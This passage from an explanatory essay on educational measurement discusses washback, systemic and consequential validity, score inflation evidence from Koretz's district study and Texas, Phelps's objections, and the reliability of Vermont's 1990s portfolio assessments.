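Other wartime records fit the story but don't confirm it. Frederiksen studied aptitude tests for the navy and wrote a report, *Validity of experimental battery of aptitude tests at Ordnance and Gunnery Schools*, on schools at the Washington Navy Yard, though the school in the story may not be one of them. In a 1946 report for the National Defense Research Committee, which organised scientific research for the US military, the psychologist Charles Bray wrote that as training became more specific, general verbal tests became less useful and special aptitude tests more necessary.

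### How much the gunnery school can prove

The change in which aptitude tests predicted grades is weaker evidence of washback than it looks. Even if the instructors had ignored the new tests and gone on lecturing from the manual, students who were good with machinery would still have done better in tests on real guns than on written ones, so mechanical aptitude tests would have become better predictors. The evidence for washback is the change in the lessons, and the account of that change rests on Frederiksen's memory of events some forty years earlier.

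There was also no similar school that kept its written tests for comparison, so something else may have changed the teaching. Bray's remark suggests that military training may have been becoming more specific in general, in which case this school might have moved towards practical work even if its tests had stayed the same. Better grades on the new tests also wouldn't, by themselves, show that the graduates kept their guns in better order at sea.

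A test could also have good effects more easily at this school than in most classrooms, because the school trained people for one job, had the equipment, and used a test that was close to a sample of that job. But a history teacher prepares students for many uses of history, and an exam can include only a few of them.

The school changed how closely the test resembled the work, so the case doesn't compare multiple-choice with constructed response. An essay on how to clear a jammed gun would also have rewarded students for studying the manual. The school's experience agrees with Finley and Benjamin's finding that people study differently for different tests, even when both tests require recall.

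Frederiksen used the story in a broader argument about schools. In the 1981 version of the paper, he argued that pressure to hold schools accountable leads them to focus on the tests that evaluators use, and that economical multiple-choice tests had almost replaced tests with written answers. The bias in his title is against teaching whatever the tests leave out. He thought conventional formats favoured crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge and skills already learned, and discouraged teaching that might develop fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

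He also answered the objection that written tests cost too much by proposing to use them in teaching, for practice and feedback. This could matter in AP chemistry, where a constructed-response test had to last 110 minutes longer than a multiple-choice test to be as precise. If the test is used only for measurement, the extra time is wasted. Much less is lost if the class would have spent that time solving chemistry problems anyway, and if students get their answers back with comments, as they seldom do after a final examination.

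### Systemic validity

John Frederiksen and Collins (1989), in *A systems approach to educational testing*, turned this concern into a standard for judging tests. (John Frederiksen and Norman Frederiksen are different researchers.) They observed that an education system may adapt to the tests used to judge it. They called a test systemically valid if it leads schools to change their curriculum and teaching, and students to change how they learn, in ways that develop the abilities the test is meant to measure.

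In Livingston's comparison, height has some validity as a measure of children's strength but no systemic validity, because a school that wanted taller pupils would have no reason to make them exercise.

Frederiksen and Collins preferred direct assessment for this reason. An indirect test of writing might ask students to find grammatical errors in printed sentences, a skill that goes along with writing well. Teachers preparing students for that test will have them correct sentences, which may raise their scores without improving their own writing. A direct test asks students to write, so teachers will prepare them for it by having them practice writing.

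Even if a test is direct, when it always sets the same kind of essay, students can memorise an outline and a few phrases that fit any topic. The proposal therefore included further principles, four of them standards for the test and four ways of helping students improve. The table applies them, with invented examples, to the paragraph on why the United States entered the First World War.

| Principle | Example |
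|---|---|
| Directness | Students write the explanation instead of choosing one |
| Scope | Over the year, the tasks cover sources, causes and consequences as well as this one event |
| Reliability | Trained scorers give the same paragraph about the same mark |
| Transparency | Students know the criteria well enough to mark a paragraph themselves |
| Self-assessment | Students mark their own drafts and compare their marks with the teacher's |
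| Repeated testing | A student who does badly can try again with another event |
| Feedback | The teacher shows which step in the explanation is missing |
| Several levels of success | A weaker student can reach a higher level without reaching the top |

The proposal also called for a library of marked examples and for training in how to use them, so that teachers and students would learn to judge work the way the official scorers do.

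Direct tests differ most from multiple-choice tests in their transparency. Examiners keep multiple-choice questions secret because a student who has seen the answer key can answer them without the knowledge. With a good direct test, students can know exactly what the scorers want and still have to learn to do it. But this depends on the rubric, since a student who knows the three-point analytic rubric for the question about 1917 can memorise three sentences.

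Frederiksen and Collins supported their principles with an argument and a sample design for an assessment system. Evidence that such a system works had to come from places that tried similar ideas, such as Vermont, Kentucky and Maryland in the 1990s. Their definition makes systemic validity hard to prove in advance, because nobody can observe how schools respond to a test until they are using it. The same test might also be systemically valid in a state that trains its teachers but not in one that only publishes the scores.

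### Messick on the consequences of testing

By older standards, effects like these had no bearing on a test's validity. Shepard recounts that from 1920 to 1950 researchers judged tests mainly by a single correlation between scores and some outcome. In 1946 the psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". The first professional standards, in 1954, listed four types of validity, each for a different purpose. One of them, concurrent validity, applied when a new test was to replace a less convenient one. Shepard's example is a multiple-choice history test that replaces an essay examination. Researchers would check whether scores on the two tests agreed, but not what students would stop practising without the essay.

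A correlation can also arise for the wrong reason. Shepard repeats Robert Guion's example, in which arm length predicted how fast people packed goods on an assembly line only because the examiners had seated everyone at an arbitrary distance from the materials. Partly because of such problems, theorists came to think that researchers must validate each use of a test separately. In 1971 Lee Cronbach wrote that "One validates, not a test, but an interpretation of data".

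Samuel Messick, of Educational Testing Service, took this further in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1994). He defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of scores and the actions people base on them. The evidence could concern the test's content, the thinking it requires, its scoring, how far results generalise to other tasks and groups, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of using the test. Messick treated consequences as one part of the evidence about what scores mean. He did not want a separate type of validity called "consequential validity", although people often use that phrase for his view.

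Messick was concerned with bad consequences that arise from either of two faults in a test. He did not hold that bad consequences alone make a test invalid.

The first fault is construct underrepresentation, which means the test misses part of what it is meant to measure. If the gunnery school meant to measure the ability to maintain guns, a written test on the manual left out handling them. A sailor who could repair a gun but could not describe the procedure in the manual's terms would get a low grade, and might lose a posting to someone less useful.

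The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the construct affects scores. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with needlessly difficult reading, which makes poor readers appear to know less than they do. Irrelevant features can also make a test too easy for some people, such as test-wise students who pick the longest option.

Suppose many recent immigrants are placed in a remedial class because of their scores on a mathematics test made up of word problems. If they don't know the mathematics, Messick would call any harm from the placement a problem of social policy. If they know the mathematics but can't follow the English, the harm comes from the test. A school could find out which is true by giving the same problems in simpler language. If the immigrants' scores rise a great deal and other students' scores hardly change, difficulty with the English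 was lowering the immigrants' scores.

The answer depends on how the school defines mathematics. Messick notes that the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics counted the ability to communicate mathematical ideas as part of "mathematical power". On that definition, some of the language missing from the simpler version belongs in the test. A school could turn a fault in its test into a policy problem by redefining what the test measures. Messick accepted that the boundary is contentious and said it must depend on evidence and argument, which leaves much room for disagreement.

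He applied the same demands to performance assessments. Reformers were promoting them on the promise that they would benefit teaching, so he wanted evidence that they did and that any harm was small. These tests can also have both faults. Each task takes so long that a test can include only a few, and a gunner's mate examined on one type of gun might not know how to handle another.

Both faults can also cause washback. Teachers under pressure are likely to neglect whatever a test leaves out and to teach irrelevant skills that raise scores, such as how to eliminate wrong options.

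### Popham's objection and Shepard's reply

In 1997 the testing expert W. James Popham published a reply titled *Consequential Validity: Right Concern – Wrong Concept*. He agreed that the people who develop and use tests should study the tests' effects, but he wanted "validity" to refer only to the accuracy of the conclusions that people draw from scores. He argued that this meaning was clear and useful, and that adding social consequences would confuse the teachers and officials who had to apply it. William Mehrens, another measurement specialist, also argued for a narrower meaning that year.

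Suppose two districts use the same accurate test of fractions. One uses it to find pupils who need help. The other publishes each teacher's results, and its teachers drop science to make time for fractions. In Popham's view, the scores support the same conclusion about fractions in both districts, and the second district has a bad policy. If validity included a test's effects, the test would be valid in one district and perhaps not in the other, and the developer would have to answer for officials' decisions that it had no part in.

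Shepard's case for the other side begins with tests of school readiness, which she had discussed in 1993. Schools used these tests to decide which children should start kindergarten and which should wait a year. A low score may accurately predict that a child will struggle. But a school that holds the child back also assumes that waiting will help, and a correlation between scores and later performance can't show that.

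Suppose children who score low on a readiness test but start school on time later average 40 on an achievement test, while high scorers average 60 (invented figures). The readiness test predicts achievement well, but if similar low scorers who wait a year also average 40, the extra year hasn't helped them. To justify making low scorers wait, researchers have to compare those who waited with similar children who did not. Shepard reports that existing comparisons found no academic benefit from the extra year and some emotional harm, yet people treated these comparisons as studies of school programmes, with no bearing on the validity of the tests.

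In her 1997 reply to the critics, Shepard argued that test use had been an accepted concern of validity for decades, and that nobody can evaluate a use without looking at its effects. This is hard to deny for the readiness tests, because calling a child "not ready" implies that the child should wait, so the meaning of the score includes a claim about what will happen. But a score on the fractions test implies nothing about whether to publish teachers' results. Shepard's argument is therefore strongest for effects that a test's promoters promise or rely on, and Popham's is strongest for effects of decisions that the scores don't imply.

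Both sides wanted someone to study the effects of tests, so part of the dispute is over the word "valid". The word matters in practice because publishers want to apply it to their tests. Shepard observed that test manuals tended to offer a little of each kind of evidence without weighing it, and that researchers who began with the meaning of scores typically never got as far as consequences. She proposed starting with the question "What does a testing practice claim to do?" She also rejected the routine defence that some information is better than none, writing that when a test does harm, it may be just as important to ask whether it would be better not to test.

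A test's effects on teaching can reduce its validity even by Popham's narrower definition, because they can make the conclusions people draw from scores less accurate. In the earlier invented example, a teacher drilled half the class in choosing explanations, and a high multiple-choice score became worse evidence that a student could write one. Researchers have found the same problem in real schools, where scores rose on a familiar test but not on an unfamiliar one.

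### When washback counts as evidence

Messick warned in a 1996 article, *Validity and Washback in Language Testing*, that good effects on teaching don't prove a test is good, even if they count in its favour. Teaching can be good or bad whatever the quality of the test, because much else in a school system affects what teachers do.

Suppose a ministry adds a speaking test to its English examination, buys new textbooks and retrains its teachers, all in the same year. A year later, pupils spend twice as much class time speaking. Any of the three changes could be the cause. Comparing these schools with others that got the books and the training but kept the old examination would help isolate the effect of the test. Even then, more speaking time would not show that the test measured speaking well, because pupils might be rehearsing answers to predictable questions.

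Messick advised test developers to work in the other direction. They should try to measure the whole construct and nothing else, and expect good washback as a likely result. This is close to Frederiksen and Collins's preference for direct tests, but Messick thought that a test's claim to be direct needed checking, since a speaking test in front of a stern examiner, for example, may partly measure nerves.

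The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, adopts much of Messick's position. It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support "the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests". That wording ties validity to use, as Shepard wanted, but still makes it a property of score interpretations, as Popham wanted. When a test has unintended consequences, the *Standards* call for investigating whether they arise from either of Messick's two faults, which are sensitivity to something irrelevant and failure to represent the construct fully.

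The *Standards* also cover tests recommended for benefits beyond the information in the scores, such as better teaching. Whoever recommends such a test should explain why the benefit is likely and support the explanation with evidence. A state that introduces written tests to improve its schools therefore needs evidence that the scores are accurate, that teachers will teach differently because of the tests, and that students will learn more as a result.

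## One school district under pressure: scores that rose on one test and not on another

When a school district's test scores rise, its students may have learned more, or they may only have got better at that test. Researchers can check by giving them an audit test, which covers the same subject but which nobody has prepared them for. If scores on the familiar test rose more than students' learning did, researchers call the excess score inflation.

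Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, examined whether gains on one test carried over to another among third-graders in a large urban US district. In the typical school they studied, three-quarters of the third-graders received free lunches. The district used ordinary commercial multiple-choice tests and published every school's median score. The researchers agreed not to name the district or its tests. Another district had withdrawn weeks before the testing because officials feared the political consequences if anyone identified the district.

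The district used one test, which the researchers call Test C, until the spring of 1986, and another, Test B, from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 students in 36 schools. If these students knew as much as the third-graders of 1986, they should have scored about as well.

The table gives the median school's score in grade equivalents. A score of 4.3 is typical of a student three months into fourth grade, and each tenth of a point is one academic month. The average for third-graders in the spring, when the district tested them, was 3.7.

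| Test and year | Mathematics | Reading | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test C, 1986 (last year of use) | 4.25 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Test B, 1987 (first year of use) | 3.7 | 3.0 | – |
| Test B, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Test C, given again in 1990 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The district's published mathematics scores dropped sharply when the test changed, then rose by six months in three years. On the old test, however, students were about four months behind those of 1986.

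Even that understates the gap between the two tests in 1990. Publishers set grade equivalents by testing a national sample, and the sample for Test B was seven years more recent and harder to match. When Koretz and colleagues recalculated the Test C results using similarly recent norms, the 1990 median in mathematics fell to 3.7, six months below the median on Test B.

The district had also scored 3.7 on Test B in the first year it used that test. So third-graders scored about average in mathematics on whichever test their teachers had not been preparing them for. The comparison is rough because the tests and the children were different, but it gives no sign that scores on Test B rose because students had become better at mathematics.

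Some schools had much larger gaps than the median. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored three years and three months lower. Only five schools did better on Test C, by three months at most. The average gap was nearly eight months, because a few schools had extremely high scores on Test B.

After 1987, reading scores on Test B rose by only one month, so there was little gain that could have been inflated, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well in reading on both tests. A change in the student population doesn't explain the fall on Test C since 1986. Scores tended to fall more in schools where minority enrolment had grown, but minority enrolment had hardly changed on average.

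### New questions, another test and another format

Koretz and colleagues also compared students' scores on Test B with the same students' scores on a second test. One group took a parallel form of Test B, with new questions of the same kind. Another took Test C. A third took a test the researchers wrote to match the content of Test B and the district's curriculum, but with multiple-choice questions that had more than one right answer and open-ended questions.

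Such questions are harder for almost anyone, so the researchers gave Test B and their own test to students in two other districts that did not use Test B, and adjusted the scale for the difference in difficulty. Any gap that remained in the first district was larger than the format's ordinary difficulty would explain.

The next table shows how much lower students scored on the second test than on Test B, in academic months and national percentile points.

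| Second test | Mathematics | Reading | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel form: new questions of the same kind | 1 month, 0 points | 1 month, 2 points | 1 month and 2 points higher |
| Test C: a different multiple-choice test | 7 months, 16 points | 0 months, 4 points | 2 months, 13 points |
| Researchers' test: same content in other formats | 7 months, 15 points | 3 months, 7 points | – |

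The results on the parallel form make it unlikely that students had simply memorised the answers to Test B, and suggest that they tried about as hard when the result didn't count. But only about 135 students took this form, and they were better at mathematics than the sample as a whole. They had also just practised on Test B, which could have hidden a loss of effort.

In mathematics, scores dropped as much on another multiple-choice test as on tests in other formats, so the familiar format can't be the only reason students scored so high on Test B. In reading, the change of format lowered scores more than the change of test did. Other students took a test in the new formats that matched the content of Test C. Their results might have shown whether the two losses add together, but the paper doesn't report them.

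### Three ways to raise a score

Students who learn more of a subject should score higher on any reasonable test of it. Teachers can raise scores in two other ways, which *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) calls reallocation and coaching.

Reallocation means moving time and effort towards the content that the test covers. Students do learn that content, and the change may be an improvement if the time came from something trivial. It inflates scores when the time comes from something that matters but isn't on the test. Suppose a third-grade mathematics test never asks students to measure anything. If a teacher replaces measuring with more multiplication, scores will rise because students have become better at multiplication, even though they are worse at measuring. A parent who takes the score to reflect mathematics as a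 whole will be misled.

Coaching means teaching students to exploit incidental features of the questions. Writers of questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually choose triangles whose sides are whole numbers, because students can't work out awkward square roots by hand. Some test-preparation advice therefore tells students to memorise the most common sets, such as 3, 4 and 5. A student who has memorised that set can find the long side of a triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 without knowing the theorem, but couldn't find it for short sides of 4 and 7, even with a calculator.

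Lorrie Shepard, who had worked on the 1991 study, gives a third-grade example in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2003). On a high-stakes test, students saw three ice cream cones and had to circle one-third of them. The district's practice materials had the same question with three umbrellas. A student can get both right by circling one object. Shepard reports that many students who have practised only this way can't circle two-thirds of three cones, let alone two-thirds of nine sticks.

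Marilyn Koczor measured an effect of this sort in a randomised experiment in 1984. Students learned to convert Roman numerals to Arabic ones, or Arabic to Roman, but not both. Koczor then tested a random half of each group in the direction they had practised and the other half in the reverse direction. Those tested in reverse scored 35 to 50 percentile points lower. Anyone who understands the numerals should be able to convert them both ways, so high scores in the practised direction greatly overstated students' understanding.

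The second tests in the 1991 study help distinguish reallocation from coaching. Reallocation should lower scores on Test C, which may cover topics that teachers had dropped, but not on the researchers' test, which covered the same content as Test B. The seven-month gap on the researchers' test therefore suggests coaching, if the researchers matched the content well.

The study didn't observe lessons, but Shepard's *Will National Tests Improve Student Learning?* reports a survey in which 68% of teachers in high-stakes districts said they prepared students for tests regularly throughout the year. She also cites an 18-month observation by Claire Rottenberg and Mary Lee Smith of elementary schools where teachers had given up real books, writing and long projects for exercises such as spotting spelling errors. Shepard attributes most score inflation to practice in the exact format of the test,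 and little to blatant cheating. Other researchers had found teachers dropping essay tests from ordinary lessons to make classroom quizzes look like the end-of-year test.

### Campbell's law and the Texas scores

In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell stated the general problem, now called Campbell's law: the more a number matters in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Here, inflated scores corrupt the number, and lessons that consist of spotting spelling errors distort the teaching. Thissen and Wainer's idea of grading candidates by which questions they choose would have failed for the same reason as soon as candidates heard about it.

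Amrein and Berliner (2002), in *High-Stakes Testing, Uncertainty, and Student Learning*, applied this principle to 18 American states that attached severe consequences to their tests. They looked at scores on four other tests, including the SAT and the National Assessment of Educational Progress. In all but one of their analyses, learning stayed the same, fell or moved in no clear direction. The SAT is a weak audit test, though, because its average depends on which students take it.

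The National Assessment is better for this purpose because it tests representative samples and nobody gains from a high score. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared its results with those of the Texas state tests, which were mostly multiple-choice. Texan students had to pass the state test to graduate, and the results affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and sometimes what they were paid.

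Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test but 0.13 on the National Assessment. Black and Hispanic students gained more on the state test, up to 0.49, while students of colour gained 0.15 on the National Assessment. If the National Assessment is the better guide, more than half of each gain on the state test was inflation. Students may not try very hard on a test without consequences, but this won't affect the trend as long as their effort is the same each time.

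The gap between black and white students' scores was shrinking on the state test but growing slightly on the National Assessment. By 1998, it was about half as large on the state test as on the National Assessment. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority students may have spent more time on test preparation. The state test was also too easy for some of the best students, whose scores could not rise any further, and this would have narrowed the gap as well.

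Some of the improvement was real. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas students gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on the National Assessment between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend but much less than on the state test.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argues that students should be expected to improve more on a test that follows their state's curriculum than on a general one, so part of the difference may be harmless reallocation. Klein and colleagues had asked how different reading and mathematics in Texas could be from those in the rest of the country. But they didn't compare the content of the two tests in detail, so they can't say how much of the gap came from reallocation and how much from coaching. The tests also differ in format, because the National Assessment has more written questions.

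Klein and colleagues gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the state tests. Schools that did well on an open-ended mathematics test also tended to do well on a multiple-choice science test (a correlation of 0.78) and on a test with hands-on science experiments (0.71). Yet a school's average on the state mathematics test was almost unrelated to its average on any of these three tests, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.03. The state test was as weakly related to the multiple-choice test as to the other two, which again suggests that format was not the main problem. However, the schools were not a representative sample. According to Education Next, state test scores were strongly related to poverty across all Texas schools, as one would expect, but almost unrelated to it in these 20.

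### Phelps's objections

The most persistent critic of the 1991 study is Richard Phelps, who has worked in test development. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps (2010) complains that the study never went further than a conference paper with preliminary findings, and that nobody can replicate it without knowing the district or the tests. The criticism is fair, and it matters most for the researchers' own test, because outsiders can't check how well its content matched Test B. The Texas comparison doesn't have this problem, because it used published results from a named state.

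Phelps also doubts that the stakes were high. Koretz and colleagues said only that people perceived the testing programme as high-stakes, while Phelps would reserve the term for formal consequences, such as a withheld diploma. Phelps also asks why, if the stakes were real, students did just as well on a parallel form that did not count. Probably the pressure was on teachers and principals, whose schools' scores became public, and eight-year-olds had little reason to care about either test. Phelps is right that the study provides no evidence about formal penalties. But if there were none, it shows that publicity alone can inflate scores.

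Curriculum changes over four years, or differences in the topics the two mathematics tests cover, could explain some of the fall on Test C. But they don't explain the equally large gap on the researchers' test, which followed the content of Test B.

Phelps attributes score inflation to lax security. In 1987 John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, reported that all fifty states were scoring above the national average on commercial elementary tests. Schools often used the same test booklets year after year, and teachers could read them beforehand. Phelps argues that Cannell exposed cheating and that researchers then blamed it on high stakes.

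To test whether lax security explained the inflated scores, Phelps used Cannell's data to estimate how far each state's scores exceeded what its results on the National Assessment would predict. The excess averaged 10.6 percentile points in states with lax security and 8.9 in states with tight security. In an analysis of only 20 states that also accounted for stakes, reuse of questions and general achievement, security made no detectable difference, and states with high-stakes tests had, if anything, less inflation. Phelps concedes that this analysis is a poor test of the security explanation, because officials could choose which of their tests to describe.

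Later evidence only partly resolves this objection. Texas used new questions every year, so students couldn't have memorised them from old booklets. But teachers gave the tests to their own students, and there were documented cases of cheating.

Cheating can also be a response to high stakes, so it is hard to treat the two as rival explanations. *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016) describes an analysis of New York's high-school exit exams, in which graders had raised the scores of 40% of the students who fell just short of passing. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) found that a raised score made a student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to take advanced courses. Phelps says high-stakes tests usually have tight security, but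 these exams did not.

Phelps makes a stronger point by citing evidence that high stakes can improve learning. The economist John Bishop found that students in places with graduation examinations did better on separate tests with no stakes, even several years before graduation. This is consistent with the evidence of inflation, because students may learn somewhat more when a test matters while their scores on that test rise by much more than the added learning would explain.

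### Audit questions inside the real test

Koretz and Béguin (2010) proposed putting audit questions into the high-stakes test itself, because separate audit tests are often unavailable and students may not take them seriously. The audit questions would cover important material but avoid the patterns that teachers have learned to expect. A question about the triangle with short sides of 4 and 7 would be suitable.

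Koretz, Jennings and colleagues tried this in New York State, where score inflation was already well established. Over three years, eighth-grade mathematics scores on the state test had risen nearly seven times as much as scores on the National Assessment had over about the same period. State officials had publicly admitted that the state scores were misleading.

Audit questions may be harder than ordinary ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that students were coached. The researchers therefore tested whether the gap between scores on the two kinds of question was wider for the students teachers had most reason to coach. These included students who had scored just below "proficient" the year before, since a small improvement would move them into the category that counted for the school. In many of the trials, the gap was wider for these students and for students in poorer schools.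 In several others, the researchers found no such difference, perhaps because each student saw only a few audit questions.

The trials that placed audit questions in the ordinary state test are the best reply to Phelps's objections about motivation and security. Students answered both kinds of question in the same sitting, so they had no reason to try less hard on one than the other. A teacher who allowed extra time would have raised scores on both. But the results are too mixed to show how much score inflation the method would miss.

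*Dan Koretz's Big Con* (Phelps) proposes running tests more securely, with outside supervisors and new questions each time, and including at least one question on every standard in the curriculum. That would prevent teachers from drilling leaked questions or dropping whole topics. It would do less about the ice cream cones, because a single question on fractions meets the requirement but doesn't cover the different ways students might need to use them. New questions help against coaching only if they also look different from the old ones.

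Education officials have shown little interest in redesigning tests to prevent score inflation. Nonpartisan Education Review quotes Koretz as writing in 2020 that the few proposals had "not affected practice". Many reformers of the 1990s hoped to solve the problem by replacing multiple-choice tests with performance assessments. In Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991), Koretz warned that the change might make inflation worse. His reasons were that performance assessments have so few tasks and that students who do well on one may do badly on the next. Teachers who prepare students for those few tasks could raise scores a great deal without improving the students' other work.

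## Vermont's portfolios: better classroom tasks, unreliable scores

When Koretz gave that warning in 1991, Vermont was trying out the first statewide assessment in the United States to rely mainly on portfolios. The state had no regular testing programme. Its education commissioner, Richard Mills, wanted one that would show how students were doing but would not narrow teaching, which tests seemed to have done in other states. After a pilot year, fourth- and eighth-graders in most of the state compiled portfolios in writing and mathematics in the 1991–92 school year. Koretz was the lead author of the main evaluations, which the research organisation RAND carried out.

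Koretz, Stecher and colleagues (1993) report in *Can Portfolios Assess Student Performance and Influence Instruction?* that each student and teacher picked five to seven "best pieces" from the year's mathematics work for the portfolio. The state asked for a mix of puzzles, applications and investigations. In one puzzle, students had to time a 15-minute egg with a seven-minute and an eleven-minute hourglass. In one investigation, they cut squares of different sizes from the corners of a sheet of graph paper, folded the sheet into an open box, and worked out which size gave the box the greatest volume.

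Volunteer teachers scored each mathematics piece from 1 to 4 on seven scales, four for problem solving and three for communication. On the scale for mathematical representations, for example, a 1 meant the student had used no representations, a 3 meant the representations were accurate and appropriate, and a 4 meant they were perceptive.

A writing portfolio contained the student's best piece from any class; a letter explaining the choice; a poem, story or personal narration; a response to something such as a book or an event; and prose from other subjects. The student's teacher gave one set of scores to the best piece and another to the rest of the portfolio, on five scales: purpose, organisation, details, voice, and usage. A second teacher rescored a sample. Students also took a "uniform test" in each subject under the same conditions.

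Mills hoped the portfolios would shift lessons from drill to problem solving and writing. Committees of teachers wrote the rubrics, and the state wanted every teacher in the two grades to learn to score the portfolios, because scoring would teach them what to aim for. The plan had much in common with Frederiksen and Collins's proposals for systemic validity.

### What teachers reported

Teaching seems to have changed. In the programme's second year, Koretz, Stecher and colleagues surveyed 519 mathematics teachers, about half of those in the fourth and eighth grades (*The Evolution of a Portfolio Program*, 1994). Among fourth-grade teachers, 83% said they spent more time on problem-solving techniques than before the portfolios, and 89% said the same of writing about mathematics. Among eighth-grade teachers, the figures were 63% and 77%.

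To make room, about two-thirds of fourth-grade teachers and just over half of eighth-grade teachers spent less time on computation, and 44% of fourth-grade teachers spent less on subjects other than mathematics and writing. In the first year, teachers also reported spending about 17 hours a month outside lessons finding tasks, preparing portfolio lessons and evaluating the results. Those hours were for mathematics alone, and fourth-grade teachers had writing portfolios to manage as well.

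Even so, the educators RAND interviewed in the first year tended to call the programme a "worthwhile burden" (Rothman, 1992). By spring 1993, more than 70% of the principals in RAND's sample said their schools used portfolios beyond the grades and subjects the state required.

All of this evidence is self-reported. RAND had no measurements from before the programme and no direct measure of learning. When the 1993 survey asked teachers whether students were learning mathematics better because of the portfolios, 51% said they were, 40% saw no difference and 9% thought the portfolios had done harm.

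The survey also found that teachers had different rules about help and revision. About 70% of fourth-grade teachers forbade parents and other outsiders to help with best pieces, but only 39% of eighth-grade teachers did. A quarter of teachers did not help students with revisions. In about 17% of classrooms students did not revise at all, and in another 15% they spent more than a full lesson revising a single piece. Only about a fifth of teachers required students to acknowledge help, so a rater usually couldn't tell how much of the work was the student's own.

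### How far two raters agreed

RAND measured rater reliability by correlating the scores that two raters gave the same work. For a machine-scored multiple-choice test, this correlation would always be 1. It doesn't measure whether a student would get the same score with a different portfolio.

*The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues, 1993) reported that the average was 0.33 in mathematics in both grades. In writing it was about 0.35 in fourth grade and 0.43 in eighth.

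Agreement rates can make such scoring look more reliable than it is. On a mathematics scale that rated what students concluded from their work, two raters gave 89% of eighth-graders the same score. But nearly everyone got a 1, so pairing the scores at random would have produced 85% agreement. In fourth-grade writing, two raters agreed on the details score for 45% of best pieces, when about 36% agreement would be expected by chance.

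Teachers could learn little from the separate scales. In fourth-grade writing, one rater's scores for the same work on two different scales correlated at 0.57 on average, while two raters' scores on the same scale correlated at only 0.34. Raters seem to have formed a general impression of a portfolio that influenced their scores on every scale, and their impressions differed. The difference between a student's 3 for organisation and 2 for details was probably noise.

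The teachers did not favour their own students. They scored the writing at most 0.04 points higher on average than the second raters did.

For 1993 the state brought all the official scoring to one site for five days, and raters practised on prescored work twice a day. Koretz, Klein and colleagues (1993) report the results alongside those of 1992 in *Interim Report*. The mathematics figures use a simple average across pieces, which was more reliable than the formula the state had used in 1992.

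| Score | Grade 4, 1992 | Grade 4, 1993 | Grade 8, 1992 | Grade 8, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one scale | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics, all scales combined | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Writing, best piece on one scale | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Writing, all scales and both parts combined | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Mathematics improved a good deal and writing hardly at all.

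### The uses that Vermont dropped

Vermont planned to report the proportion of students who reached each level on each scale, and to compare schools or districts, but never to publish scores for individual students. In February 1992, before the first results, the state board dropped its plan to report on each school and chose to report on supervisory unions (groups of neighbouring districts) instead, according to Education Week (1992). After RAND's findings, the state gave up most of its remaining reporting plans for that year but kept the statewide averages.

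Those averages were precise, with margins of error of 0.04 to 0.06 points in fourth-grade mathematics, because they covered nearly 2,000 students. A large sample doesn't correct the proportion of students at each score in the same way, because random error spreads scores out and puts too many students at the extremes. On the scale for understanding the task, 17% of fourth-graders scored 2, but Koretz and colleagues estimated that only about 8% would have with reliable scoring.

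School averages were imprecise mainly because the schools were small. The median Vermont school had 24 fourth-graders. In a school with 14 portfolios, the average score for purpose in writing had a margin of error of 0.4 points, and perfect scoring would have reduced it only to 0.3. Half of all schools had averages between 2.8 and 3.2, so most comparisons between small schools would have been meaningless on any test.

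Supervisory unions had average scores too similar to be worth comparing. In fourth-grade mathematics in 1993, 48 of the 58 unions had averages within 0.1 points of the state's. Koretz and colleagues could distinguish 5 to 18 of the 58 from the state average, depending on how they allowed for the similarity of students in the same school.

### Why the raters disagreed

RAND suspected the rubrics, the training and the variety of tasks, but could not separate their effects.

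The rubrics had to fit any work a student might hand in. A mathematics rater had to remember 28 definitions, four for each of the seven scales, and decide what "perceptive" meant for the egg timer and then for the cardboard box. In writing, the scale's labels described frequency, from "rarely" to "extensively", while the fuller descriptions mostly concerned quality. Raters also had no set method for combining several pieces into one score for the rest of the portfolio.

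Training was uneven because Vermont wanted as many teachers as possible to take part. RAND heard that many writing teachers had learned to treat scores within one point of each other as close enough. On a four-point scale, a rater who always gives a 3 comes within one point of every score except 1.

Koretz and colleagues found 70 different mathematics tasks in 43 portfolios from three fourth-grade classrooms, and only two of the tasks appeared in more than one classroom. If every student answers the same question, trainers can show raters sample answers to that question at each score level, but in Vermont a rater might have to compare one student's puzzle with another's survey.

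Scoring was much more reliable on the uniform writing test, where raters used the same five scales but everyone in a grade answered the same question. With the scales combined, two raters' scores correlated at 0.87 in fourth grade and 0.82 in eighth. The portfolio correlations that year were 0.49 and 0.60, even though a portfolio gave raters several pieces to judge instead of one. The comparison is imperfect because the state's contractor hired raters who were not Vermont teachers for the uniform test.

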